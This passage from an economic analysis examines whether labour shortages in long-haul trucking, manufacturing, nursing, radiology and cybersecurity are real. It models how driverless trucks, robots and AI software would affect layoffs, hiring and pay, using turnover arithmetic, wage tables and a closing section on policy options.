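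Viscelli, like Mohan and Vaishnav, expected people to keep doing the local driving. But Aurora now plans to move from trips between terminals toward trips that end at customers' own sites, according to an investor summary, *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*. If it succeeds, fewer local jobs will be available to offset the loss of long-haul ones. Mohan and Vaishnav already doubted that the extra local work would make up for the lost hours.

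Gittleman and Monaco were right that somebody has to do the other parts of a driver's job, but that person does not have to ride in the truck. Drivers used to have to set out warning triangles when a truck stopped on the shoulder, but Fong explained that the federal government now lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. If a tire blows out, Aurora sends one of its own staff, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

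Mohan and Vaishnav's lower figure, 10 percent of long-haul hours, fits the present network well, since Aurora's routes run through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. But that limit will not last, because Aurora's trucks can now drive at night and in fog, and the company has been working on rain and heavy wind. Snow and ice would still keep the trucks out of much of the country for part of the year.

The department's assumption of gradual adoption has held so far, since the few hundred driverless trucks in use are a tiny share of the total. The government has also been removing licensed drivers since 2025, which the department could not have foreseen. Their removal leaves more work that driverless trucks can do without causing layoffs. The accuracy of the department's forecast will depend on what happens once factories can build tens of thousands of driverless trucks.

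### A simple model of layoffs

A short formula shows how adoption and departures interact:

drivers laid off in a year = driver-equivalents added by machines − occupational exits − growth in demand for drivers

A driver-equivalent is the work one human driver does in a year, and growth is the number of extra drivers carriers would need without new machines. If the result is negative, carriers lay nobody off and instead hire that many people.

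The first step is to estimate how many drivers' work one driverless truck can do. The truck can run about 20 hours a day, nearly twice the 11 hours a person may legally drive. Aurora's sales targets imply a similar ratio. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, and aims to charge at least $2 a mile for its full service, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Aurora's results. At exactly $2 a mile, each truck would cover 200,000 miles a year. The typical driver in Viscelli's truck-stop interviews covered about 2,400 miles a week, or 120,000 in a 50-week year, so one truck would do the work of about 1.7 drivers. Two is a reasonable round number, though a truck that seldom waited for freight could do more.

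Suppose there are 300,000 long-distance truckload drivers, 10 percent of them leave the occupation each year and freight does not grow. Then:

- Adding 10,000 driverless trucks a year does the work of 20,000 drivers. Since 30,000 leave, carriers lay nobody off and hire 10,000 new drivers.
- Adding 15,000 trucks does the work of 30,000 drivers. Carriers lay nobody off but also stop hiring.
- Adding 30,000 trucks does the work of 60,000 drivers, so carriers lay off 30,000.

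Even in the first case, carriers hire 20,000 fewer people a year than they would have without the machines.

Aurora's target is 200 trucks by the end of 2026. They would do the work of 400 drivers, about as many as leave the occupation every five days in the example. If 1,000 trucks were added each year, natural departures would still be fifteen times the number of drivers whose work the new trucks took over. If many truckload drivers lose their jobs in 2027, driverless trucks will probably not be the main cause.

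### What a shortage adds

If the shortage were real and carriers had 60,000 jobs that nobody would take at the going wage, the first 30,000 driverless trucks could do that work without replacing any current driver.

But a shortage, unlike the yearly departure of drivers, can absorb those trucks only once. If carriers added 30,000 trucks a year, a shortage of 60,000 would postpone the first layoffs by one year. At Roush's planned rate of 1,000 a year, filling the shortage would take 30 years, long enough for pay and the number of drivers to adjust. The size of the shortage therefore matters most when adoption is fast, even though the shortage is then filled soonest.

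The loss of drivers under the new licensing rules works the same way. If all 28,000 drivers removed so far had worked in truckload, 14,000 driverless trucks could do their work. After that, room for more driverless trucks would again have to come from drivers leaving.

### Why 90 percent turnover is the wrong figure

The formula gives a very different result with truckload carriers' turnover instead of occupational exits. At 90 percent turnover, 270,000 of the 300,000 drivers leave their carriers each year. With that number, the formula suggests that carriers could add 135,000 driverless trucks in one year, enough to do 270,000 drivers' work, without displacing anyone.

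That can't be right, because most of those drivers are only changing carriers. If the exit rate were 10 percent, 240,000 of them would have no driving job.

Turnover is useful only for forecasting whether a single carrier will have to dismiss drivers. Hirschbach has signed a memorandum of understanding to add 500 of Aurora's trucks in 2027 and 2028, enough to do the work of 1,000 drivers. If its turnover is high, it might cut that many driver jobs just by hiring less, but the drivers who left would still need other carriers to be hiring.

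The table shows how first-year layoffs in a workforce of 300,000 drivers vary with the rate of departure, assuming no growth and two driver-equivalents per truck.

| Trucks added in a year | 5% leave the occupation | 10% leave | 15% leave | 90%, using turnover by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
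| 60,000 | 105,000 | 90,000 | 75,000 | 0 |

About 12 percent of all heavy-truck drivers leave each year, and the share is probably higher in truckload, so the 15 percent column looks more realistic than the 5 percent column. But the exit rate would probably fall as carriers automated.

### Departures slow down when hiring stops

New drivers are the most likely to quit trucking. When carriers stop hiring them, fewer drivers leave, so carriers can automate fewer jobs without laying anyone off.

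Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 drivers are in their first year and 40 percent of them quit the occupation, while one in fifteen of the other 270,000 quits. Then 12,000 beginners and 18,000 experienced drivers leave, or 10 percent of all drivers. Suppose also that carriers add 10,000 driverless trucks a year, enough to do the work of 20,000 drivers.

In the first year 30,000 people leave, and carriers hire 10,000 beginners instead of 30,000. In the second year only 22,000 leave, so carriers hire 2,000. In the third year 18,000 leave, fewer than the 20,000 jobs eliminated that year, so carriers lay off 2,000 drivers. If the exit rate had stayed at 10 percent, the first layoffs would have come in the seventh year.

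Any forecast that relies on drivers leaving at a fixed rate to prevent layoffs has this weakness. The invented numbers may exaggerate it, since some experienced drivers would leave early if they expected machines to take their jobs. But others might keep a job they would once have quit, because they would have fewer to move to. The departure rate could also fall in a recession, when other blue-collar jobs are scarce and carriers need fewer drivers anyway.

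### Steady and accelerating adoption

Even with a constant exit rate, layoffs grow over time, because a smaller workforce has fewer people leaving it. If carriers add 30,000 driverless trucks every year, the first year's 30,000 layoffs are the smallest:

| Year | Drivers at the start | Leave the occupation | Laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 240,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 |
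| 3 | 180,000 | 18,000 | 42,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 54,000 |

By the end, 210,000 drivers have lost their jobs and 90,000 have left on their own. This is an extreme case because it assumes that machines can do all long-distance truckload work, including irregular trips and winter driving.

New products usually spread slowly at first and then speed up, which can hide the risk to drivers' jobs for years. Aurora thinks 170,000 driverless trucks are possible by 2035. If each did the work of two drivers, together they could do the work of 340,000, more than the entire long-distance truckload workforce in the example.

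Suppose the national fleet of driverless trucks grows by the same percentage every year, slightly more than doubling each time, from 200 at the end of 2026 to 170,000 at the end of 2035. If 10 percent of drivers leave each year and freight doesn't grow, there would be no layoffs through 2032. Carriers would then lay off about 14,000 drivers in 2033, 62,000 in 2034 and 126,000 in 2035. If they instead added the same total number of trucks evenly over the nine years, layoffs would start in 2027, but the worst year would have about 32,000.

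Growth in freight would help less than the industry suggests. Torc cites a forecast equivalent to about 2 percent growth a year. In the accelerating case, that would cut layoffs in 2033 to about 3,000, but the total over the three years would still be slightly more than 200,000. Growth would lead carriers to hire more drivers before driverless trucks arrived in large numbers, and those drivers would then lose their jobs too. By lowering prices, driverless trucks might attract extra freight, some of it from railroads, but they would also carry much of it.

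A fleet of 170,000 by 2035 is far from certain. On the accelerating path, factories would have to build about 90,000 driverless trucks in the last year, 90 times the rate Aurora planned with Roush. The next two years look easier. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expects its revenue in 2027 to be 150 percent higher than in late 2026. The number of trucks could grow faster than revenue, because Aurora will start moving customers to a cheaper plan in which they own the truck and pay at least 85 cents a mile for the driving software.

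### Local jobs and regional losses

The model leaves out the local jobs that driverless trucks create, which matter most on short routes. A truck that covers 200,000 miles a year makes about 830 one-way trips between Dallas and Houston. If each trip requires a local driver for an hour and a half at each end, which is a guess, the total is 2,500 hours, or a full year's work at 50 hours a week. The truck would do the work of two long-haul drivers but eliminate only one job overall. On the 600-mile trip to El Paso, it would require only 1,000 hours of local driving and eliminate about 1.6 jobs. Direct delivery to customers would remove most of this local work.

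Losses in one region can also be missed in national figures. Mohan and Vaishnav's estimate for the southern states, 10 percent of long-haul hours, would correspond to about 30,000 of the 300,000 drivers. If 10 percent of those drivers left each year, 3,000 jobs would open up, and 1,500 driverless trucks could fill them all. Roush plans to produce 1,000 trucks a year, two-thirds of that number.

Long-distance drivers can adapt to this kind of loss more easily than most workers, because the same license lets them haul freight on any route in the country. A driver who loses the Dallas to Houston run may find work hauling to Chicago, especially while drivers are as scarce as they were in 2026. But a driver who used to get home every night might have to spend weeks away, and layoff figures would not include that loss.

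## The tests applied to factories, nursing, radiology and cybersecurity

Other industries make the same argument as trucking, but there is less evidence to check it against. Few have decades of turnover surveys or a long public debate over the size of the shortage. But anyone can apply the same seven questions to another occupation, mostly using public data.

| Question | Data to look for | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
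|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the shortage figure, and how? | Method notes and survey questions | A count of posts that stayed open at a stated wage | A forecast that ignores pay, or a total that includes retirements |
| Is pay rising relative to other jobs? | Government pay surveys | Steady relative gains while posts stay empty | Flat or falling relative pay |
| Do empty posts reflect turnover? | Quit rates and time to refill a post | Low turnover and searches that last for months | High turnover and quick refills |
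| How long does training take, and can pay move? | License rules, school places, who sets pay | Years of training, or schools with no room | Training in weeks, and employers free to raise pay |
| Do conditions explain the vacancies? | Qualified people working elsewhere | Few qualified people outside the job | Many of them, and better employers with full staffs |
| Where do the machines go, and how many? | Orders, sites, work done per machine | Posts that nobody would have filled | Posts that are easy to fill, or more work than the gap |
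| What happens to staff and beginners? | Hours, pay, hiring by experience | Steady hours, rising pay, continued hiring | Lost hours or raises, or fewer beginners |

The questions about the figure, pay and turnover test premise 1, that employers have more posts than willing, qualified workers at current pay. The questions about training and conditions address premise 2, that better offers would not fill the posts in a reasonable time. The last two rows cover premise 3, that machines do no more than the missing work, and premise 4, that current staff lose nothing. Rising relative pay is a sign of scarcity, but it undermines premise 2 if it also attracts workers.

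Public data cannot show what an employer would have done without a machine, so any answer on premise 3 is an estimate. The questions also cannot settle how many nurses a hospital should have, or whether cheaper goods justify a lost raise. They cover the machines now in use, so an occupation that passes this year can fail when a better machine arrives.

The table compares median yearly pay in May 2019 and May 2024, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers.

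| Occupation | 2019 | 2024 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | $39,810 | $49,500 | 24% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | $45,260 | $57,440 | 27% |
| Registered nurses | $73,300 | $93,600 | 28% |
| Information security analysts | $99,730 | $124,910 | 25% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $25,280 | $34,900 | 38% |

Pay growth for nurses, security analysts and truck drivers was within four percentage points of the general rise, although employers in all three fields complained loudly of shortages. Only the aides' pay grew much faster. Pay rose quickly in many low-wage jobs after the pandemic, so even the aides' gain is not clear evidence of a shortage of aides in particular.

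### Factories

The usual shortage figure for American factories comes from *Taking charge* (2024), a report by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, which is affiliated with the manufacturers' main lobby. The report estimates that manufacturers will need 3.8 million workers between 2024 and 2033, and that 1.9 million of these jobs could go unfilled. The 3.8 million includes 2.8 million to replace retirees, 760,000 for growth in the industry and 230,000 for jobs from three federal spending laws.

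So almost three-quarters of the total is replacement hiring, like most of the 1.2 million "additional" drivers on Ezzy's slide, and forecast growth is about one million. But the study calls all 3.8 million "net new employees". *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the mistake by describing 3.8 million jobs "being created".

The 1.9 million figure is harder to check. A footnote lists federal labor force statistics and White House estimates of private investment as inputs, but does not show how they produce the estimate that half the jobs will go unfilled. The study also included a survey of just over 200 manufacturers. None of this is a count of vacancies at a stated wage.

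Under the forecast, manufacturers would fill only 1.9 million posts while 2.8 million people retired, so employment would fall by 900,000 over the decade and unfilled posts would rise by about 190,000 a year. Employment has fallen, from close to 13 million in January 2024 to 12.64 million in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manufacturing* page. But vacancies have not risen as forecast. The forecast implied about half a million unfilled posts on top of the ordinary number by August 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings* (2026) puts the total for that month, including ordinary vacancies, at 522,000.

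Turnover accounts for much of that total. About 319,000 people left manufacturing jobs in July 2026, a rate of 3.8 million a year, or 30 percent of the workforce. At that rate, manufacturers replace as many people in one year as Deloitte expects them to need over ten years. If refilling a post took four weeks, as in the trucking example, turnover alone would leave about 290,000 posts open at any time.

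An earlier edition of the forecast, Deloitte (2021), projected 2.1 million unfilled manufacturing jobs by 2030. Openings would have to quadruple in four years to reach that number.

Yet the labor market for factory workers is tight. Unemployment among people who last worked in manufacturing was 3.3 percent in August, which implies roughly 430,000 unemployed people, fewer than the number of job openings. Factory pay has also started to rise relative to pay in the private sector as a whole. The table gives yearly growth in hourly pay for production and other nonsupervisory workers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average Hourly Earnings of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Manufacturing* (2026) and the matching series for *Total Private* (2026).

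| 2026 | Manufacturing | All private industry |
|---|---|---|
| April | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| May | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| June | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| July | 4.1% | 3.2% |

By Blank and Stigler's test, that is a sign of a shortage, though a recent one, since factory pay had grown only slightly faster than other pay in the year to February. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table B-8. Average hourly and weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory employees*, factory production workers earned $29.77 an hour in February 2026, 7 percent less than the private-sector average of $32.03 and 23 percent less than construction workers. At the present pace, they would need about seven years to catch up with the average. Factory workers earn more each week than the average worker, $1,235 against $1,083, because they work nearly eight more hours.

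Premise 2 is therefore weak for ordinary production jobs. Pedersen states the premise as strongly as anyone in the headline of a June 2026 opinion piece, *The factory floor ran out of people*, which adds that no hiring strategy will fix the problem. But the Century Foundation recommends starting pay above what competing sectors offer, a strategy most manufacturers have yet to try. Dollars & Sense's *Better Wages and Working Conditions* (2025) makes the same case. Deloitte's survey asked manufacturers which measures did most to attract and keep staff. The options included benefits, flexible shifts, training, child care and housing, but not higher wages.

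Some of the obstacles were the employers' own rules. One executive told Deloitte that the company used to require fluent English. After it dropped the rule and worked with local groups to recruit refugees and immigrants, it retained 76 percent of them, well above its rate for other workers. A packaging company whose staff are mostly former prisoners loses far fewer people than the average manufacturer. A consulting firm chose these success stories, but each describes willing workers whom other factories were turning away.

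Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Manufacturing Job Openings Surge 29%*, a newer report, supports the same conclusion. Applications rose 4 percent between July 2025 and July 2026, while hires fell 6 percent. If people had stopped wanting factory work, applications should have dropped. Employers may be getting unsuitable applicants, or they may be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

The industry has a stronger case with technicians. Someone who repairs industrial machinery may need a two-year degree, and training programs are small. A program that the Manufacturing Institute runs with community colleges had produced about 1,800 graduates in 12 years, while factories employed 270,000 maintenance technicians in 2022. Deloitte expects technician jobs to grow six times as fast as production jobs between 2025 and 2030. For technicians, premises 1 and 2 could both hold for several years.

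But robots make that shortage worse. Davies (2026), in *الروبوتات تسد نقص العمالة في الشركات الأمريكية*, an Arabic edition of a Financial Times report, cites an index of skilled-trades shortages that ranks the technicians who install and maintain automated systems as scarcer than almost any other group. Zitz (2026), in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, also expects demand to move from machine operators to technicians and trainers. A factory that buys robots because it cannot find operators may then be unable to find technicians to keep the robots running.

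Davies reports that North American companies ordered nearly 11,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Peggy Johnson, who heads the humanoid-robot maker Agility, told the newspaper that industrial companies face an existential problem because they cannot get workers. Older employees are retiring, she said, younger people do not want the jobs, and the government is trying to bring more factories home. An executive at Path Robotics, which also sells robots, made a similar link to worker shortages in an interview for *Robots could boost US manufacturing as America races to keep pace* (Compton and Curto, 2026).

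Sebastián Montalvo, a customer who runs M3 Aerospace, a Texas supplier with 11 employees, gave Davies a plainer account. He said the company now has one operator for each machine and might in future have one for every five, which would let it grow faster with fewer people. At that ratio, a shop with ten machines and ten operators could expand to 50 machines without hiring or dismissing anyone. Without robots, it would need 40 more operators. Whether the robots would be filling 40 vacancies or replacing 40 workers depends on whether the shop could have hired those operators, and Montalvo's remark was about growth and staffing levels, not about trouble finding operators.

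Nationally, the number of new robots still looks small compared with the number of workers retiring. The International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026) counts 38,400 installations in 2025. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot added in the United States between 1990 and 2007 reduced employment by about 3.3 workers. At that rate, the 2025 robots would eliminate about 127,000 jobs, less than half of the 280,000 retirements a year in Deloitte's forecast. The true number is probably lower, since some new robots replace old ones. Premise 3 fails to the extent that factories would have refilled the eliminated jobs, but retirements allow factories to cut those jobs without mass layoffs.

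Few humanoid robots do real work yet. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that makers shipped close to 25,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year before. Chinese companies made 95 percent of them. About 70 percent of the robots shipped went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centers, leaving roughly 7,500 in real work. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months, or about 400 per working day. Agility charges around $500,000 for a trial, so the first buyers probably have a serious staffing problem or a large research budget. Gartner, a research firm, expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in regular production or supply-chain work through 2028.

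The early evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Pay is rising, which is evidence against the idea that robots have already taken away workers' bargaining power. But between May and August 2026, manufacturers added 43,000 jobs while the number of production and nonsupervisory workers fell by 13,000. Three months of preliminary data are weak evidence, but if the pattern lasted for a few years while robot orders kept rising, it would suggest that factory-floor workers were not sharing in the industry's growth.

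The wider job market may soon test whether factories face a real labor shortage. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). When other employers stop hiring, factories should find recruits more easily. If manufacturers still cannot fill posts at competitive pay in 2027, they will have a much stronger case that the shortage is real than they have now.

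### Nursing and elder care

The federal Health Resources and Services Administration publishes the main forecast for nursing. In 2024 it projected a national shortage of about 208,000 full-time registered nurses in 2037, or 6 percent of the number needed. The agency does not sell anything to hospitals, which makes it a better source than a trade association. But its method resembles ATA's. It assumes that current patterns of patient care, and of nurses' working hours and departures, will continue, and it does not account for the possibility that higher pay could close the gap.

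The agency's past projections show how sensitive the result is. In 2017 it projected a surplus of 293,800 registered nurses in 2030. Five years later it projected a shortage of 63,720 for the same year. The pandemic was a good reason to revise the forecast, but the change of more than 350,000 nurses is larger than the shortage the agency now expects in 2037.

More people hold nursing licenses than work as nurses. In its 2018 survey, the agency found 3.96 million licensed registered nurses living in the United States, of whom 3.27 million had nursing jobs. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses, argues from such figures that the country has enough nurses but too few good nursing jobs. The argument has some merit, because bringing back 30 percent of the other 685,000 would cover the projected shortage. But many of them had retired, and the number of working age who would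 return for a better job is much smaller than 685,000.

Hospital vacancy rates are better evidence about the present. NSI Nursing Solutions, a recruiting company that surveys hospitals every year, reported a vacancy rate for registered nurses of 17 percent in its 2022 report and 9.6 percent in its 2025 report. Turnover fell from 27.1 to 16.4 percent over the same period. NSI has an interest in making recruitment look hard, so the declines it reports are more convincing than the rates themselves.

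The formula for empty seats shows how much of the remaining vacancy turnover can explain. Hospitals in the 2025 report took an average of 83 days to hire an experienced nurse. With turnover of 16.4 percent, that leaves 3.7 percent of posts empty:

16.4% × 83 / 365 = 3.7%

The other 5.9 percent must come from new posts, posts that hospitals chose not to fill, or a lack of candidates. Turnover accounts for less than half of the hospital vacancies, while it could account for nearly all the empty seats in long-distance trucking. An 83-day search also suggests that candidates are scarce. Premise 1 therefore has better support in hospitals than in trucking.

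Limits on training also strengthen the case. A registered nurse needs two to four years of study, and nursing schools are short of teachers and hospital placements. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing counted 80,162 qualified applications that its programs turned away in 2024. One person can send several applications, so fewer people than that were turned away. Higher pay for nurses cannot increase the number of graduates while the schools lack places, and it may draw teachers back to hospital work.

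Recent pay data do not suggest a worsening nursing shortage. Hourly pay in private education and health services rose 1.8 percent in the year to August 2026, compared with 3.1 percent across all private industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table B-3. Average hourly and weekly earnings of all employees*. The category mixes nurses with teachers, aides and receptionists, and hospitals cannot easily raise prices for patients on government insurance. Even so, employers who badly need staff seldom raise pay more slowly than other employers do.

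For nurses, then, premise 2 holds over a year or two but weakens over a decade. In the meantime, better staffing and schedules could keep more current nurses in bedside care, as the fall in turnover since the pandemic suggests.

Companies that sell AI "nurses" cite a labor shortage to promote their products, much as Aurora does. Hippocratic AI, a California company, makes software that telephones patients before and after treatment, and it presents the product as an answer to a global shortage of health workers. In March 2024 Quartz reported that the company charged about $9 an hour, compared with median pay of $39.05 for a human nurse.

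Whether the software replaces nurses depends less on its price than on which calls it makes. Many hospitals do not phone every patient a week after discharge, because no nurse has the time. Software that makes those calls does work that would otherwise go undone, and premise 3 holds. If a hospital instead closes a call center staffed by nurses, the software has replaced them, regardless of the vacancy rate on the wards. Those nurses cannot always move to a ward, because some took telephone work due to a bad back or a need for regular hours. Sellers could show which case applies by publishing who, if anyone, made the calls before their software did.

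Elder care in homes and care facilities relies more on aides than on registered nurses. The median home health or personal care aide earned $16.78 an hour in 2024, while nonsupervisory retail workers averaged $22.03 in February 2026. A median and an average from different years are not strictly comparable, but that mismatch alone can't explain a gap of more than $5. Most aides can learn the job in weeks, so by the training test, employers should be able to attract more of them by raising pay.

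Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, covers much of the country's long-term care, and states set its rates. An agency that raises wages without a higher rate loses money. As with teachers, pay cannot rise to meet the shortage, so premise 2 is true for the agency and false for the state. A care home may be unable to find aides at $17 an hour even though the legislature could end the shortage by raising Medicaid rates.

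Machines have done best in nursing, judging by the Japanese nursing homes that added staff after adopting robots, so Premise 3 probably holds for devices that lift or monitor residents. Premise 4 is less likely to hold in the United States than in Japan, where staffing rules prevent homes from making deep cuts. If an American state treated monitoring robots as a reason to hold down Medicaid rates, aides could get the robots instead of a raise.

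### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years software would read medical images better than radiologists could. Hospitals now say they have too few radiologists. Companies that sell imaging software have therefore stopped predicting that it will replace radiologists and now offer it as a way to help with the shortage.

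The Royal College of Radiologists, the profession's body in Britain, put the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 29 percent in 2024 and expected it to reach 39 percent by 2029. The college compares the number of radiologists in post with the number it thinks patients need, so the figure partly measures social need. The college also found that the National Health Service had spent £325 million in a year on outsourced reports, overtime and temporary doctors. Employers who pay extra to get scans read want more radiologists than they have, so there is also a shortage in the economist's sense.

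American data are similar. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, and that vacancy rates were at a record high. In the Medscape surveys behind the income figures, the average for all specialist doctors rose 40 percent over the same period, from $284,000 to $398,000. Radiologists' income therefore grew faster than the specialist average, as we would expect in a dynamic shortage, but the difference was modest for a ten-year period.

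No employer can train a radiologist quickly. After college, an American spends four years in medical school, a year as an intern and four years in a radiology residency. Even a doctor drawn to radiology by the pay today would not finish training for years. The number of residencies is also limited, because Congress capped most federal funding for them in 1997. Hospitals offered 1,208 radiology places in 2025, a record but only 4 percent more than the year before. Premise 2 holds more firmly for radiology than in the other cases, although Congress could weaken it by funding more residencies.

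In 2025, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body funded by American radiologists, projected that the supply of radiologists would grow by 26 percent between 2023 and 2055 if the number of residents stayed the same. Demand for imaging would grow by between 17 and 27 percent, depending on the type of scan, so the shortage would persist without getting much worse. For premise 3, this means that the gap AI can fill would stay roughly its present size even as the software improved.

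Radiologists have worked alongside AI for a decade, and the US government has cleared more than 700 imaging products that use it. The number of radiologists has not fallen. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than when Hinton made his prediction, and used hundreds of AI models. Existing radiologists have kept their jobs and their pay has risen, and hospitals have kept hiring beginners. On the evidence up to 2025, radiology also passes premise 4.

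One reason is that reading images takes up less of the job than outsiders assume. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. At Northwestern University, radiologists who used AI to draft reports on X-rays finished them 15.5 percent faster, according to a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in JAMA Network Open.

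Suppose a department has work for 100 radiologists but employs 90, who spend 36 percent of their time reading scans. If AI saves 15.5 percent of their reading time, it saves 5.6 percent of their total time. The department then needs 94.4 radiologists and is still short. The shortage disappears when AI saves 28 percent of reading time, or about 10 percent of total time. Beyond that point, AI would begin to replace radiologists unless doctors ordered more scans.

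Software may already have passed that mark in reading screening mammograms. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each one. In a trial of 80,000 women that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, AI decided which images needed a second reader, and the number of readings fell by 44 percent with no fewer cancers found. This helps screening programs that cannot find enough radiologists. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to cut.

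Hinton's forecast failed partly because the software of the time could do only narrow tasks. AI has improved much since most of these figures appeared, and a system that could write a reliable report on any scan by itself would do far more than that software could. Radiology's pass on premise 3 depends on how much reading the software takes over. Hospitals should track that amount now that they can compare it with a shortage of known size.

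### Cybersecurity

The largest shortage figure in any of these fields comes from ISC2, an association that certifies cybersecurity professionals and charges them for exams and membership. In 2024 it estimated that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and that 4.8 million more were needed. Taken literally, the estimate means that 47 percent of cybersecurity jobs were unfilled.

ISC2 defined the gap as the difference between the number of people organizations need to secure themselves properly and the number available. This measures social need, and employers had not created most of the posts. In 2024 the gap grew by 19 percent while the workforce grew by 0.1 percent. For the first time, respondents attributed staff shortages to a lack of budget more often than to a lack of talent, and a quarter reported layoffs in their departments. An employer that lays off security staff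 does not want more of them at the going wage, even if it needs them to be secure.

Sellers have nonetheless treated the gap as a count of vacancies. When Microsoft introduced its AI assistant Security Copilot in 2023, it said a shortage of skilled people had led to an estimated 3.4 million job openings. That figure was ISC2's estimate of the workforce gap for 2022. In its 2025 study, ISC2 stopped publishing the number and wrote about missing skills instead. ATA had made a similar change a few months earlier, shifting its focus from the number of drivers to their quality.

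CyberSeek, a website with federal support, counted 514,000 advertisements for cybersecurity jobs in the United States in the year to April 2025. This is closer to real demand, but it covers a whole year of hiring. If advertisements stayed up for six weeks on average, about 59,000 would have been open at any one time. Employers also advertise the same job on several sites and sometimes post jobs they do not mean to fill soon.

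Pay confirms that the general shortage is small. Security analysts' median pay rose 25 percent between 2019 and 2024, about the same as everyone else's. If employers had been bidding for nearly twice as many people as existed, pay should have risen much faster. Some specialists are surely scarce, because it takes years to become good at investigating a break-in, and a company with an attacker in its network cannot wait for a graduate to learn. Premises 1 and 2 may both be true of those specialists, but neither is true of the field as a whole.

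The entry-level cybersecurity market does not look like a shortage. In ISC2's 2024 survey, 31 percent of respondents said their teams had no entry-level staff. Many employers ask for several years' experience even for junior posts, so, like J.B. Hunt in 1997, they are competing for people whom others have trained.

A small company that could never afford a security analyst may be able to afford software that watches its network. The software takes nobody's job, because the company was never going to hire an analyst. Premise 3 can therefore hold even where premise 1 fails, and it probably does for many customers. The claim then becomes that AI supplies protection people could not pay for, which is true and useful but has little to do with missing workers.

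The evidence is different for companies that already have security teams. In May 2025 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would cut 500 jobs, or 5 percent of its workforce. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told employees that AI "flattens our hiring curve". The cuts covered many kinds of staff, and companies sometimes blame AI for savings they wanted anyway. Still, CrowdStrike said it would need to hire fewer people, even though its industry is the one with the 4.8 million missing workers.

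AI would first automate the tasks that beginners do, such as sorting through alerts to find the few that matter. In a 2025 ISC2 survey of its members, 52 percent of respondents thought AI would reduce the need for entry-level staff, and 31 percent thought it would create new kinds of junior jobs. The survey recorded opinions rather than actual hiring, but they match the fall in hiring of young workers that "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" reports.

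Premise 4 is therefore the one most likely to fail in cybersecurity, and its failure would take years to show. Current analysts could keep their jobs and benefit from AI. But as in trucking, hiring fewer beginners now could leave too few experienced workers, and raising pay could not quickly fix a shortage of skilled investigators in the 2030s.

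## Policy when the shortage may not be real

If carriers cannot find qualified people, the obvious remedies are to train more drivers, lower the age limit, admit foreign drivers or let trucks drive themselves. Those remedies do little to improve a job that qualified people are avoiding, and some would make it worse. Subsidized training, for example, makes it cheaper for carriers to keep losing drivers. If machines are about to replace drivers, the priority is to help the people who lose work.

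| Diagnosis | Possible remedies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few qualified people | Training grants, interstate drivers under 21, work visas, faster approval of driverless trucks | The under-21 pilot has ended, the government is removing foreign drivers, and a bill on driverless trucks has cleared only a House committee |
| A bad job | Pay for waiting, overtime pay, truck parking, action against unsafe carriers | Federal grants are paying for parking, but drivers still have no federal right to overtime |
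| Machines replacing drivers | Notice, income support, retraining, a share of the savings, a human in every cab | Bills in Congress would fund retraining and count job losses, and the Teamsters are suing California |

### Drivers under 21

A 19-year-old with a commercial license may haul a load more than 700 miles from El Paso to Houston, but not across the nearby state line into New Mexico. Supporters of a lower age limit argue that people who can't drive interstate at 18 will have settled into another trade by 21. In 2021 Congress ordered a three-year test of interstate driving with room for 3,000 apprentices aged 18 to 20. Only 76 had enrolled by June 2025, the date of the last published count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program* (2026).

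Each apprentice had to complete 400 hours of probation, with an experienced driver in the passenger seat. By June 2025, 42 had finished and four were still on probation. Another 16 had withdrawn, eight had been removed from the program by their carriers, and six had turned 21.

Carriers showed little interest in the pilot, even though their trade body had reported a shortage of 80,000 drivers. Only 211 applied, and FMCSA, the federal truck-safety agency, rejected 88 of them for failing its safety criteria. In March 2024 Congress removed a requirement that carriers register their apprenticeships with the Labor Department, but applications still fell to 12 in the first half of 2025, after 112 in the first year and a half and 87 in 2024. The pilot suggests that carriers did not need teenage drivers in those years, when freight was weak, but they might be more interested in 2026.

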